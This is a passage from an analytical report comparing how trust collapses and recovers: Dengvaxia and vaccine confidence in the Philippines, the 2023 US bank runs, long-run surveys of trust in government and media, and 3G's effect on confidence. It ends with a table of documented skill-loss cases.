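Parents could not easily tell whether their own child was at risk. The vaccine only partly protected children who had already had dengue, so some of them still fell ill. The public and the media widely blamed the vaccine for severe cases and deaths among vaccinated children, though it could not have caused all of them.

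Before the warning, the World Health Organization's vaccine advisers had mentioned a "theoretical possibility" of risk to some children and called for more research to protect public confidence, according to Scientific American's *How the World’s First Dengue Vaccination Drive Ended in Disaster*. They still recommended the vaccine for places where most people had already had dengue.

### A loss of confidence in all vaccines

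*Vaccine confidence plummets in the Philippines following dengue vaccine scare* (Larson, Hartigan-Go and de Figueiredo, 2018) measured the scare's effect on public opinion by comparing a 2018 survey of 1,500 people with results from 2015.

| Strongly agreed that vaccines are | 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Important | 93% | 32% |
| Safe | 82% | 21% |
| Effective | 82% | 22% |

The questions were about vaccines in general, so this is good evidence that the fall in stated trust extended well beyond Dengvaxia. But someone who moved from "strongly agree" to "agree" counts as a loss in these figures. *An Assessment of the Expanded Program on Immunization (EPI) in the Philippines* (Ulep and Uy, 2021) reports that the share who agreed at all that vaccines are safe fell from about 98 percent before the controversy to 66 percent in 2018. That is still a very large drop, but it is about half the drop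 in strong agreement, and most Filipinos still thought vaccines were safe at the lowest point.

Such declines seem to be rare. *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake* (de Figueiredo, Simas and colleagues, 2020) combined surveys from 149 countries and found that confidence in the importance, safety and effectiveness of vaccines fell in five of them between 2015 and 2019. It may have missed some declines, because 67 of the countries had only one survey.

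Larson blamed the political reaction more than the medical risk. LSHTM's *Dramatic drop in public confidence after Philippines dengue vaccine controversy* notes that other countries simply updated their guidelines, whereas Philippine politicians publicly accused the officials and scientists involved. Kenneth Hartigan-Go, one of Larson's co-authors, was a former health undersecretary and a respondent in complaints over Dengvaxia, according to GMA News' *A Crisis of Trust*. His personal interest casts more doubt on this explanation than on the survey results. The political outrage may have been a consequence of lost trust as well as a cause, since hundreds of thousands of parents had just learned that a government program might have endangered their children.

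### Measles vaccination and the 2019 outbreak

People's behavior also changed, though less than their survey answers did. In February 2018 a health undersecretary said only 60 percent of children were getting their scheduled vaccines, against a target of about 85 percent (Santos 2018, *Dengue vaccine panic in Philippines*). Over the whole year, the share of children receiving a first dose of measles vaccine fell from 80 to 69 percent, according to *Mapping routine measles vaccination in low- and middle-income countries*.

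A measles outbreak followed. Reported cases rose from 2,428 in 2017 to 20,827 in 2018 and 48,525 in 2019. In the first weeks of 2019, 189 people died among almost 12,000 cases (*Philippines battles spike in measles cases*). Measles can also cause a brain disease that appears years after the infection and is almost always fatal. *Subacute Sclerosing Panencephalitis after Measles Outbreaks, the Philippines, 2007–2022* (Palisoc, Ramones and Jamora, 2026) reviewed 20 children with this disease at one hospital. Four had probably caught measles during the 2018–2019 outbreak, and more cases may still emerge.

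The main objection to blaming Dengvaxia is that measles vaccination had already been declining for years. First-dose coverage was 92 percent from 2004 to 2007 and had fallen to 80 percent by 2015. The share of toddlers with all their basic vaccines fell from 77 percent in 2013 to 70 percent in 2017, according to *Beyond the Dengvaxia scare* (2019).

Ulep and Uy attribute the long decline mostly to vaccine shortages. The government failed to buy enough vaccine in 2013, clinics ran out, and coverage in 2014 fell to its lowest level in decades even though nearly everyone thought vaccines were safe. The Philippines had 58,848 measles cases that year, more than in 2019. Supply may also have mattered in 2018, when the country ran out of measles vaccine nationally while the public was worried about Dengvaxia. Nobody seems to have worked out how much of the 11-point drop was due to each.

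The timing of an outbreak also depends on how many unprotected children have accumulated. Suppose 100 children are born each year. At 80 percent coverage, 20 a year miss the vaccine, or 100 over five years. If coverage then drops to 69 percent, 31 miss it in the sixth year. The 11 extra children are less than a tenth of the 131 now unprotected, so one year of distrust can't have created most of the vulnerability. This example leaves out catch-up campaigns and children who become immune by catching measles, and a few more unprotected children can matter a lot if an outbreak is already close.

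Ulep and Uy do think distrust played a role in 2018, because wealthier Filipinos lost more confidence than poorer ones and vaccination also fell more among the wealthy. But the two declines did not happen together. Their figures on vaccination by wealth come from household surveys, the latest in 2017. Between 2013 and 2017, full basic vaccination fell by about 11 points among the richest fifth and 8 points among the poorest three-fifths, so nearly all of that difference must have arisen before Sanofi's warning.

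Distrust of Dengvaxia probably reduced measles vaccination, but by no more than about 11 points in the first year and likely by less. Over roughly the same period, the share of survey respondents who strongly agreed that vaccines are important fell by 61 points. A model that treats survey answers as a measure of what people will do would have greatly overestimated the effect on vaccination.

Behavior can change much more for a single vaccine. In Japan, about 70 percent of girls born from 1994 to 1998 received the vaccine against HPV, a virus that can cause cervical cancer. After a safety scare in 2013, the health ministry stopped actively recommending it, and only 0.6 percent of girls born in 2000 received it. Japan had some of the world's lowest confidence in vaccines in 2015, but de Figueiredo and colleagues have no survey from before the scare, so they can't tell whether distrust spread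 from the HPV vaccine to others.

### Partial recovery

Ulep and Uy report three later surveys, all from very early 2021 or earlier. Agreement that vaccines are safe rose to 76 percent, then 87 and 88 percent, so Filipinos had regained about 70 percent of the lost agreement within roughly three years.

Strong agreement also recovered, and de Figueiredo and colleagues estimated that by December 2019 it was about 23 points below its 2015 level on all three questions, a much smaller gap than in early 2018. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 6 to 40 points for safety. Belief that vaccines are important recovered more than belief that they are safe or effective. The measles outbreak may have reminded parents why they needed vaccines, but no one has tested this, and the recovery seems to have begun before the worst of the outbreak.

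The pandemic makes it hard to follow the recovery any further. *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance* describes confidence as rebounding by 2020, before a long lockdown and a strict vaccine mandate put new strains on it. A speaker summarized in *Proceedings of the second annual dengue endgame summit* said that fears about Dengvaxia also reduced uptake of COVID-19 vaccines in the Philippines and nearby countries. If so, distrust also spread to vaccines that didn't exist at the time of the scare, but the summary gives no figures.

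Vaccination itself did not recover. First-dose measles coverage was 64 percent in 2021, lower than at the height of the controversy. In *Restoring public trust in vaccines*, the newspaper columnist Eleanor Pinugu cites full immunization rates of only 60 to 70 percent from 2018 to 2022 and argues that the country has yet to recover from Dengvaxia. But the column's survey figures stop in 2018, and later surveys suggest that trust was recovering. Lockdowns and supply problems could keep vaccination low even after most people have stopped worrying about safety.

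### How a bank run feeds itself

A bank invests or lends most of the money people deposit, so it can't repay everyone at once. Suppose 100 people have each deposited $1,000, and the bank has put the $100,000 into bonds. The bonds will pay back in full in five years, but if the bank sold them today it would get only $90,000. The bank can repay all the depositors if they stay calm, but if they all ask for their money today, the first 90 get everything and the last ten get nothing.

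Depositors can safely wait if they expect the others to wait, but should withdraw first if they expect a run, even if the bonds are sound, so both calm and panic are self-fulfilling. Bad news makes panic more likely, partly because each depositor knows that the others have seen it. Gam, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Risky Tweets in Quiet Times*, draw on economic theory in which a bank's weakness starts the withdrawals and the fear that others will withdraw amplifies them.

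Deposit insurance removes insured depositors' reason to run, because the government repays them even if the bank fails. The US limit is $250,000 per depositor at each bank for each type of account, which covers most households but not a company that keeps its payroll in the bank.

### Silicon Valley Bank, Signature and First Republic

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and the venture capital firms that funded them. Insurance covered only 6 percent of its deposits. The bank had bought large amounts of long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. On March 8, 2023, it announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed to raise money.

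The next day, depositors withdrew $42 billion, a quarter of all deposits. They had requested another 62 percent for March 10, but California's banking regulator closed the bank first. In its review, the Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" and faulted its own supervisors for not acting forcefully enough. By March 2026, the Federal Reserve had hired an outside party to review the failure again, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *Independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure to be conducted* (2026).

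Runs on two other banks began on March 10. At Signature Bank in New York, customers withdrew 20 percent of deposits within hours, and regulators closed it that weekend. First Republic Bank in San Francisco lost about 14 percent of its deposits on March 10 and 23 percent on the next business day.

In the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023), the economist Jonathan Rose compared these runs with the worst earlier ones since the Great Depression. The table also includes Silvergate, a bank that served cryptocurrency firms and suffered a run in late 2022.

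| Bank | Start of run | Insured share of deposits | Deposits withdrawn | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois | May 1984 | 15% | 30% | 10 days |
| Washington Mutual | September 2008 | 74% | 10% | 16 days |
| Wachovia | September 2008 | 61% | 4% | 19 days |
| Silvergate | Late 2022 | 11% | 52% | Possibly 7 days or less |
| SVB | March 9, 2023 | 6% | 25%, plus 62% due the next day | 1 day |
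| Signature | March 10, 2023 | 10% | 20%, plus 9% due the next day | 1 day |
| First Republic | March 10, 2023 | 32% | 57% | About 7 to 14 days |

Insurance accounts for much of the difference in size between the two runs. SVB was about to lose 87 percent of its deposits, nearly nine times the share that Washington Mutual lost, but only 26 percent of Washington Mutual's deposits were uninsured. If all the withdrawals were of uninsured deposits, Washington Mutual lost about 39 percent of them, compared with about 93 percent at SVB, and the ratio falls to between two and three. Some insured customers probably left Washington Mutual too, so this comparison somewhat understates the difference.

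Deposit insurance doesn't explain the difference in speed. Continental Illinois had almost as few insured deposits as SVB, but it took ten days to lose 30 percent of its deposits, a little more than SVB lost in one day.

### Phones, tweets and connected depositors

Rose is skeptical that recent runs were faster because people could move money by phone. Large companies have held most of the money in these runs, and they could already withdraw it electronically by the late 1970s. An official at the time called the 1984 run on Continental Illinois "lightning fast". Phones may have saved smaller depositors a few hours or a day or two, but there is little evidence that the technology of 1984 or 2008 delayed depositors by several days.

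Rose puts more weight on how closely the depositors were connected. SVB's customers were in touch with one another during the run and shared venture capital backers, who reportedly advised them to withdraw. Many of Signature's depositors were cryptocurrency firms that used the bank to pay each other instantly. Signature's run consisted of about 1,600 withdrawals averaging $11.6 million. Continental Illinois also relied on big companies, but they came from many industries.

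This is plausible for SVB and Signature, but First Republic fits less well. Its customers don't seem to have shared backers to the same degree, yet they withdrew 37 percent of deposits in two business days. They had just watched SVB fail, so they may have guessed what other depositors would do without knowing them. With only seven runs to compare, we also can't easily separate the effect of connected depositors from that of uninsured ones, because the banks with the most connected customers also had the least deposit insurance.

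Social media may have helped depositors watch each other. Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, found that banks with high exposure to Twitter before the run lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value during it. An earlier version of the paper, which compared the most exposed third of banks with the rest, gave 6.6 points. Among already vulnerable banks, those with more Twitter exposure also had larger deposit outflows that quarter. Attention seemed to matter more than whether the tweets were negative, as one would expect if depositors were worried mainly that others would withdraw their money.

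Twitter users may simply have paid more attention to banks whose customers tend to leave quickly. Gam and colleagues looked for the same effect in calmer times, from 2009 to 2022. When a bank performed badly, it lost some of its less stable deposits, and this response was 74 percent stronger for the third of banks with the most Twitter attention than for the third with the least. Core deposits, most of which are small or insured, didn't respond. Gam and colleagues got similar results when they compared banks with similar characteristics. The data support the idea that attention makes withdrawals larger, but because they are quarterly, they can't show that attention makes withdrawals happen in hours.

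The evidence on digital banking is less direct, because it concerns customers who were looking for better returns rather than fleeing a failing bank. In *Destabilizing Digital "Bank Walks"*, Koont, Santos and Zingales (2024) found that a 4.25 percentage point rise in interest rates, about what happened in 2022, lowered deposit growth by 7.2 percent at banks without digital services and by 10.6 to 16.6 percent at banks with them. In an earlier version, they found that insured deposits left at a similar rate to uninsured ones. Fear of losing money would have affected mainly the uninsured.

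Benmelech, Yang and Zator come closer to measuring the runs themselves in *Bank Branch Density and Bank Runs*. They found that banks with few branches for their size lost more uninsured deposits in the 2023 crisis. They think digital banking had let these banks attract large sums that customers then withdrew just as easily. If so, digital banking contributed to the runs partly by helping to create the concentrated, uninsured deposits that Rose blames.

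Uninsured deposits are the most convincing explanation for why these runs were so large, and connections among the depositors probably explain much of the speed at SVB. Social media likely made the runs larger and faster. The argument that mobile apps were a major cause of the speed is weak, because the biggest depositors had been able to move money electronically for decades.

### What stopped the bank runs

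On Sunday, March 12, the government guaranteed all deposits at SVB and Signature, including those above the insurance limit. The Federal Reserve also offered banks loans of up to a year, accepting their bonds as security at face value. In the 100-depositor example, the bank could borrow the full $100,000 instead of selling its bonds for $90,000, so no depositor would need to withdraw before the others. Banks had borrowed about $74 billion under the program by April 19, according to GAO (2023).

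Withdrawals at First Republic stabilized by the week ending March 24, about two weeks after they began. By late April, withdrawals had slowed at many banks, the Associated Press (2023) reported, but First Republic was still in danger even though 11 large banks had deposited $30 billion there. Regulators closed it on May 1. The emergency measures probably stopped the spread by removing the reason for it, but it may also have slowed because the most vulnerable banks had already had runs. The guarantee formally covered only the two failed banks, so depositors elsewhere had to guess that the government would protect them too.

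Distrust also spread fairly selectively among banks. First Republic and Signature both had many uninsured deposits, so their customers had reason to think their banks might be next. Someone who moves money from one bank to another has lost trust in the first bank, not in banking. Distrust of Dengvaxia spread further, reaching measles vaccine even though it did not share Dengvaxia's particular risk. The same health department was responsible for both vaccines, and *Scared, powerless, insulted and embarrassed* reports that Filipino parents' trust in the government fell as well.

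### Bank runs and trust in science or courts

In some cascade models, once trust falls below a certain level, it keeps falling on its own. Banks have such a level because each withdrawal leaves less money for the remaining depositors, but few other institutions work this way.

With vaccination, the incentives work almost in reverse. An unvaccinated child is unlikely to be exposed to measles if nearly every other child has had the vaccine. As more parents refuse, measles spreads and each remaining parent has a stronger reason to vaccinate. These incentives slow a collapse instead of speeding it up, but they don't guarantee a recovery, since frightened parents may not see it that way.

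People who distrust the courts usually gain nothing by being the first to stop using them. Someone trying to collect a debt or contest a will may have nowhere else to go, and the wait gets shorter if other people stop suing. Likewise, a scientific finding stays just as true and useful when other people stop believing it. Distrust can still spread through rumor, politics or shared disappointment, but it takes longer than a bank run because nobody loses money by waiting a day.

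Obeying the courts is a partial exception. A company that expects its competitors to ignore court rulings also expects to lose money by following them, so disobedience could lead to more disobedience, much as bank withdrawals lead to more withdrawals. The same is true of paying taxes. A forecast of sudden collapse would be more believable for obeying courts and paying taxes than for general confidence in judges or scientists.

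Bank runs are also unusually easy to stop, because a government can promise to cover the losses. The closest equivalent for a vaccine scare may be help for people the vaccine has harmed. *Trust in Transition* describes research by Nurmi and Jaakola on Finnish parents. They distinguish long-standing suspicion of institutions from sudden distrust after an unexpected reaction to a vaccine. They argue that professionals can repair sudden distrust by taking parents' concerns seriously and, where the vaccine did cause harm, by providing medical and financial support. Their evidence comes from interviews with parents who had refused some or all vaccines for their children, so it doesn't show how often this works or how long it takes.

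## Long-run surveys of trust in government and the news

Dengvaxia lost people's trust within months, and Silicon Valley Bank lost it within days. To judge how unusual that is, we need to know how fast trust changes in ordinary times. Some of the longest records come from the United States, where pollsters have asked about trust in the federal government since 1958 and in the news media since 1972.

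### Trust in the US government

In 1958 the National Election Study, an academic survey, asked Americans how often they trusted the government in Washington to do what is right. Seventy-three percent answered "just about always" or "most of the time". Several pollsters have repeated the question since, and Bell (2025) compiled the results in *Public Trust in Government*.

| Date | Trusted the government | Context |
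|---|---|---|
| December 1958 | 73% | First survey |
| October 1964 | 77% | Highest reading |
| October 1972 | 53% | Vietnam War |
| December 1974 | 36% | Months after President Nixon resigned over Watergate |
| March 1980 | 26% | Economic troubles |
| November 1984 | 46% | President Reagan's re-election |
| June 1994 | 17% | Lowest reading of the 1990s |
| October 2001 | 60% | Weeks after the September 11 attacks |
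| October 2011 | 10% | Lowest reading, a few years after the financial crisis |
| September 2025 | 17% | Just before a government shutdown |

Trust in government fell by 56 points in the 67 years from the first survey to September 2025, or 0.8 points a year. But about two-thirds of the decline since the peak came between 1964 and 1974, when trust fell by 41 points, or about 4 points a year. Of those 41 points, 17 came in the last two years, during the Watergate scandal. Trust was back above 40 percent in 1984, although the 1964 to 1974 trend, if it had continued, would have brought it to zero by about 1983.

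Trust in government fell even more steeply in the decade after September 11, from 60 to 10 percent, but that decline starts from a brief surge. Polls by CBS and The New York Times put trust at 31 percent in January 2001, 55 percent that October and 38 percent the following July. From January 2001 to its low in 2011, trust fell by about 2 points a year.

Some of the changes also come from switching between pollsters. In October 2008, one poll found that 17 percent trusted the government, while the National Election Study found 31 percent. Since 1990, that study has usually found more trust than the CBS and New York Times polls. It supplied all the readings before 1976 but none of the latest ones, so the table may somewhat overstate the long decline.

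Trust seems to have stayed very low since. Gallup's *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (2026) reports a record low on a different question, so the result isn't directly comparable with Bell's series.

### Trust in the news media

Gallup asks Americans how much they trust newspapers, television and radio to report the news "fully, accurately and fairly". Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S.* (2025) reports that between 68 and 72 percent had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the 1970s. The next reading, in 1997, was 53 percent. Trust fell to 44 percent in 2004, has not returned to a majority since, and reached 28 percent in 2025. *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026) reports that it had risen to 33 percent in September 2026.

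Trust in the media has fallen by about 0.7 points a year since 1972. The steepest long fall was from 45 percent in 2018 to 28 percent in 2025, or 2.4 points a year. Yet trust was no lower in 2026 than in 2016, because it had already dropped to 32 percent in 2016, according to Gallup's *Americans' Trust in Media Remains at Trend Low*. The 2016 reading came during a bitter presidential campaign, and trust recovered within two years.

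Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026) reports that the share of Americans with at least some trust in information from national news organizations fell from 76 percent in February 2016 to 62 percent in September 2026, or 1.3 points a year. Pew's results differ from Gallup's for the same decade, probably in part because Pew's first reading came seven months before Gallup's 2016 poll. Pew also sets a lower bar, counting anyone with at least "some" trust. Trust in local news fell less, from 82 to 75 percent.

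Declines this slow are hard to detect in surveys. Gallup's September 2026 poll of 1,000 people had a margin of error of 4 points, so two such polls have to differ by almost 6 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. A decline of 0.7 or 0.8 points a year takes seven or eight years to become that large, though a pollster who asks every year could confirm the trend sooner. The 5-point rise in media trust in 2026 is just below the threshold, but it was probably real, because Pew found a 6-point rise over the same year.

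The decline in vaccine confidence around the Philippine vaccine scare was exceptionally fast compared with these rates. The share of people who strongly agreed that vaccines are important fell by about 20 percentage points a year between 2015 and 2018.

### Trust and the party in power

Americans' trust in the federal government changes much faster within each party than it does nationally. Between August 2020 and April 2021, as Joe Biden replaced Donald Trump as president, trust rose from 12 to 36 percent among Democrats and fell from 28 to 9 percent among Republicans, while the overall figure rose only from 20 to 24 percent. After Trump returned to office, Republicans again trusted the government more than Democrats did.

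A survey of only Republicans in those eight months would have shown a collapse in trust as fast as the one in the Philippines. The collapse reversed when their party regained the presidency, so a forecaster who sees trust fall suddenly in one group should check whether it rose in another.

Trust has fallen among both the president's supporters and opponents, so the swings don't explain the long decline. The table below uses one of Bell's polls from each of six presidencies.

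| Poll | President | President's party | Other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1964 | Johnson (Democrat) | 80% | 73% |
| January 1987 | Reagan (Republican) | 51% | 39% |
| October 1997 | Clinton (Democrat) | 46% | 32% |
| February 2006 | Bush (Republican) | 53% | 20% |
| October 2013 | Obama (Democrat) | 27% | 10% |
| September 2025 | Trump (Republican) | 26% | 9% |

The decline was less steady than these six polls suggest. For example, only 11 percent of Republicans trusted the government in polls in 1993 and 1994. Still, a Gallup analysis reported in FOX 13 News' *Public trust in government shifts depending on which party holds power* also found that trust among the president's opponents has fallen sharply in recent decades, and that independents have lost confidence.

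Partisanship also affects whether people believe official information. AP-NORC (2026), a polling center, found that the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26 to 49 percent between 2024 and 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 72 to 41 percent. Measured trust can vary widely with the question asked. Partnership for Public Service's *The State of Public Trust in Government 2025* (2025) puts Democrats' trust in the federal government at 31 percent, more than three times Bell's figure for September 2025.

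Trust in the news follows politics less closely than trust in government does. Gallup found that Democrats' trust in the media rose from 51 percent in 2016 to 76 percent in 2018, then fell back to 51 percent by 2025. Republicans' trust rose from 8 to 22 percent between 2025 and 2026, although the president was the same.

### Parliaments and police in 143 countries

If people were losing trust in institutions generally, their trust in the police and the courts should fall along with their trust in politicians. Valgarðsson and colleagues (2025) tested this by pooling 3,377 national survey results from 143 countries, covering about 5.3 million people between 1958 and 2019. The surveys asked about three representative institutions (parliaments, governments and political parties) and three that carry out decisions (the civil service, the legal system and the police).

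The surveys used different wordings and scales, so the researchers reduced every answer to "trusts" or "does not trust". Their main statistical model treated each survey as an imperfect measure of the underlying level of trust in that country and year. If one question regularly drew more trusting answers than another, the model adjusted for the wording instead of counting the gap as a change in trust. This also let the researchers combine data from countries that had used different surveys.

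The worldwide trends cover only the 89 countries that had been democracies for most of the period. The main model doesn't give results in percentage points, but two other methods do. One fits a straight line through individuals' answers, and the other estimates a common trend from the national results.

| Institution | Change 1990–2019, straight line | Change 1990–2019, common trend |
|---|---|---|
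| Parliament | −8.4 points | −18 points |
| Government | −7.3 points | −13 points |
| Civil service | +5.2 points | – |
| Police | +12.5 points | +15 points |

Trust in parliaments fell by between 0.3 and 0.6 points a year, depending on the estimation method, which is slower than the long-run decline in trust in the US government. The same pattern was found with every method: trust in parliaments and governments fell, while trust in the police rose. Trust in legal systems showed no clear worldwide trend.

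Trust in parliament fell in about 36 democracies and rose in six: Denmark, Ecuador, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. Most of the other countries had no clear trend. In several southern European countries, much of the loss came in a sharp drop around the 2008 financial crisis. In Latin America, trust rose until the early 2010s and then fell steeply.

Valgarðsson and colleagues conclude that people judge each institution at least partly on its own record, and that the growing distrust is aimed at elected politicians rather than the state as a whole. The correlations over time within countries support this. Trust in parliament, government and parties moved closely together (correlations of at least 0.81), but trust in the police barely moved with any of them (0.11 to 0.17). The study doesn't test what caused the declines, so it can't show how the conduct of politicians or the police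 affected trust.

Recent US surveys show a similar division. *How Americans View Federal Agencies* (Atske, 2026) reports that Americans viewed eight of 12 federal agencies more favorably than unfavorably, despite their low trust in the federal government. The National Park Service, the National Weather Service and the Postal Service did especially well. *Americans are losing faith in their fellow voters* (Scribner, 2026) reports that 67 percent trusted their local government. *Trust in news hits record low* (Advanced Television, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a survey of 48 countries and territories. Overall trust in news was the lowest since the survey began measuring it in 2015, but trust in most individual news brands was holding up.

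The United States may nonetheless be closer to a general loss of trust than most democracies. Saad (2026) found in *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* that Americans' average confidence in national institutions has been below 30 percent for five years. The share of Americans who trust their fellow citizens' judgment in a democracy fell from 86 percent in 1976 to 51 percent in 2026, about 0.7 points a year. Trust in legal systems has also fallen in many countries in eastern Europe and Latin America, and apparently in the United States more recently, according to The News Minute's *Trust in politics is in long-term decline around the world*.

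### The arrival of mobile internet

These surveys can't show how much of the decline is due to technology, because wars, recessions and scandals happened at the same time. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) isolated the effect of one technology by using the uneven spread of 3G mobile networks, the first that let people browse the web freely and watch or upload videos on a phone. The paper matched maps of 3G coverage to Gallup interviews with about 840,000 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017.

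Their basic method was to compare changes in confidence between regions that gained 3G coverage and regions that didn't. Suppose confidence in the government falls from 50 to 45 percent in a region that gains 3G, and from 50 to 48 percent in a region that doesn't. The 2-point fall in the second region is an estimate of the effect of everything else, which leaves 3 points for 3G. The comparison is valid only if confidence would have changed by the same amount in both regions without 3G.

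Guriev and colleagues found that confidence did not start falling before 3G arrived, as it would have if phone companies had expanded first into places where it was already declining. The link between 3G and lower confidence also held after they adjusted for income, unemployment and anything that affected a whole country in a given year. The older 2G networks, which mainly carried calls and texts, had no negative effect on confidence.

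The researchers also used lightning to estimate the effect of 3G separately. Frequent strikes cause power surges that make mobile networks more expensive to run, so 3G spread more slowly in regions with more lightning. Lightning presumably has little direct effect on people's opinion of their government, so the researchers could compare regions by how often it struck. This comparison confirmed the original result.

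In the average region, 39 percent of the population gained 3G coverage over the decade. This reduced confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 percent, and raised the share who thought the government was corrupt by 1.4 points. If the effect is proportional to coverage, going from no coverage to full coverage would reduce confidence by about 6 points.

A loss of 2.5 points over a decade is 0.25 points a year, which happens to match the straight-line estimate of the worldwide decline in trust in governments from 1990 to 2019. Mobile internet could therefore account for a good part of the decline after 2008, but the two studies cover different countries. Trust was also already falling before 3G existed, and its steepest fall in the US came decades before smartphones.

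### When people learn of real misconduct

The effect of 3G varied greatly with what people could read on their phones and what they already knew.

| Where | Effect of 3G on approval of the government |
|---|---|
| Internet censored | None |
| Internet uncensored, traditional media censored | Larger fall |
| Internet uncensored, traditional media freer | Smaller fall |
| Least corrupt countries | Rise |

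More people went online even in countries that censored the internet, so going online doesn't seem to reduce trust unless people can also get political information that the government doesn't control. Where newspapers and television were free to report bad news, they had already reported much of it, so phones added less. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, people who learned more about their government presumably found it better than they had expected.

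Guriev and colleagues also compared people's beliefs with records of actual corruption. Corruption scandals made people think their government was more corrupt, especially in regions with 3G. They found a similar pattern with the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak of documents about offshore companies. This is good evidence that people were partly learning the truth. 3G had no effect on confidence in the local police, whom people can observe without the internet. Direct observation may help explain why trust in the police didn't follow trust in parliaments elsewhere.

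False stories could have contributed too. Guriev and colleagues had no data to test this systematically, but they describe how supporters of Jair Bolsonaro spread false claims through WhatsApp during Brazil's 2018 election. The results for European elections are also hard to explain by better information alone. As 3G spread between 2007 and 2018, governing parties lost 4.7 percentage points of the vote in the average region. Populist parties on the right and left gained, but other opposition parties did not, even though voters who had only learned that their government was corrupt could have turned to any of its opponents.

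Falling trust is not always a loss, because trust in an institution that doesn't deserve it harms people. British courts trusted the Post Office's Horizon accounting system for years and convicted hundreds of innocent people as a result. The Post Office's later loss of reputation was overdue. Americans who trusted their government less after Watergate had learned that a president had covered up crimes. Counting every such fall as damage would make it look better to hide misconduct than to expose it.

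Low trust in the news doesn't necessarily mean people want less scrutiny of politicians. In August 2026, 80 percent of Americans thought criticism by news organizations kept political leaders from doing things they shouldn't, according to Pew Research Center's *Majorities in Both Parties Say Media Criticism Keeps Politicians in Check* (2026).

Partisan swings in trust are harder to judge. When a new president changes the government's policies, a voter who opposes the changes has some reason to doubt that it will "do what is right". The changes are a weaker reason to doubt an agency's figures on inflation or jobs if the same staff still collect them in the same way. But distrust is reasonable if the new administration has interfered with the figures. The surveys measure how much people trust an institution, so judging whether people should trust it requires separate evidence about what it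 has done.

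## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Long-run surveys of trust in government aren't tied to the date a technology was adopted, so they can't show how long it took to damage trust. Most of the other cases have at least some of the dates for a comparison. A blank cell below means nobody measured the loss or the date doesn't apply. In the trust cases, "recognition" is when someone in authority acknowledged the fault, which may be years before the public reacted.

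| Case | Adoption | End of routine practice or training | First evidence of loss | Recognition | Recovery | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celestial navigation, US Navy | 1995 | 1998–2006 | | By 2011 | Partial, from 2011 | Good dates, no tests |
| Ship-handling, US Navy | 2003 | 2003 (resumed 2010) | | 2017 | | Tests, but no baseline |
| Hand-flying, airlines | About 1980 | Dwindled | | 2013 | | Good tests, no baseline |
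| Slide rules | 1972 | Late 1970s | | | | Sales and production dates only |
| Written division, Dutch schools | About 1987 | Dwindled | By 1997 | 2004 | None by 2016 | Repeated tests, cause unclear |
| Rain forecasting, US | 1972 | Did not end | None by 2012 | | | Long record, but only of forecasts made with computer guidance |
| Fixed-asset accounting, Finland | 2008 | 2008 | 2016 | 2016 | Improving by 2017 | Interviews |
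| Fogbank | | Late 1980s | About 2000 | About 2000 | 2008 | Official accounts |
| Lockheed L-1011 | | | Mid-1970s | | | Detailed records, but forgetting is inferred |
| Colonoscopy, Poland | Late 2021 | Did not end | Early 2022 | 2025 | | Before-and-after study, patients may differ |
| Colonoscopy, Japan | 2021 | Did not end | None by 2023 | | | One center, not randomized |
| Voting computers, Netherlands | 1994 | | 2006 (officials) | 2007 | None by 2023 | Official records, one voter survey |
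| Horizon, UK | 1999 | 2002 | 2024 | 2019 | Partial by 2026 | Court findings, frequent polls |
| Dengvaxia, Philippines | 2016 | | 2018 | 2017 | Partial by 2021 | Repeated surveys |
| Silicon Valley Bank | | | March 2023 | March 2023 | Runs elsewhere eased by April 2023 | Deposit records |

The table leaves out short experiments, including the Norwegian endoscopists, who used AI for only one phase of a study.

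Navigation and hand-flying are among the most familiar examples of lost skill, but nobody knows when either loss began. The better-documented cases are mostly those where someone was already keeping records for another reason, such as testing schools or tracking brands.

### Patterns and exceptions

Individuals who stop practicing lose fluency within months to a few years. US flying rules reflect this, and allow less time for mental skills. According to Casner and colleagues, pilots can still fly by sight without passengers after almost two years away, but they lose the right to fly on instruments after six months. Pilots can keep their physical control skills with very little practice. Most of the 16 airline pilots in Casner's study handled the aircraft well with both the autopilot and the flight director off, though only two flew that way even occasionally.

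Institutions usually lose a skill because someone decides to stop teaching or using it. The Naval Academy cut a course, Dutch schools adopted lessons without traditional long division, and the US government stopped making Fogbank. The timing of such a decision may have little to do with the technology. The review that led the Naval Academy to drop celestial navigation was partly a response to a cheating scandal in which 24 students were expelled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (2015). Without the scandal, the course might have lasted longer, and the skill would appear to have faded more slowly. The Finnish accounting firm is an exception. Its managers never decided to end training, but the accountants stopped paying attention to it.

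Institutions often recognize a loss only after an accident or a scandal. The Navy first tested its junior officers systematically after the 2017 collisions. But Cito found the decline in written division through routine national tests, and the Navy brought back celestial navigation without an accident to prompt it. Whether anyone looks for a fault seems to matter more than how hard it is to find. After the Dutch government had been promoting voting computers for 12 years, campaigners took less than five minutes on live television to show how to replace the program in one, according to EDRi's *European e-voting machines cracked by Dutch group* (2006).

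Trust usually falls slowly, as in the long-run American surveys, but much faster after bad news, as in the Philippines. However, exposing a fault doesn't always cause a rapid loss of trust. Most Dutch voters went on trusting voting computers after the broadcast, and the Post Office's reputation survived the High Court judgment. Filipino parents had their own children at stake and bank depositors had their own money, which probably helps explain why they reacted so quickly.

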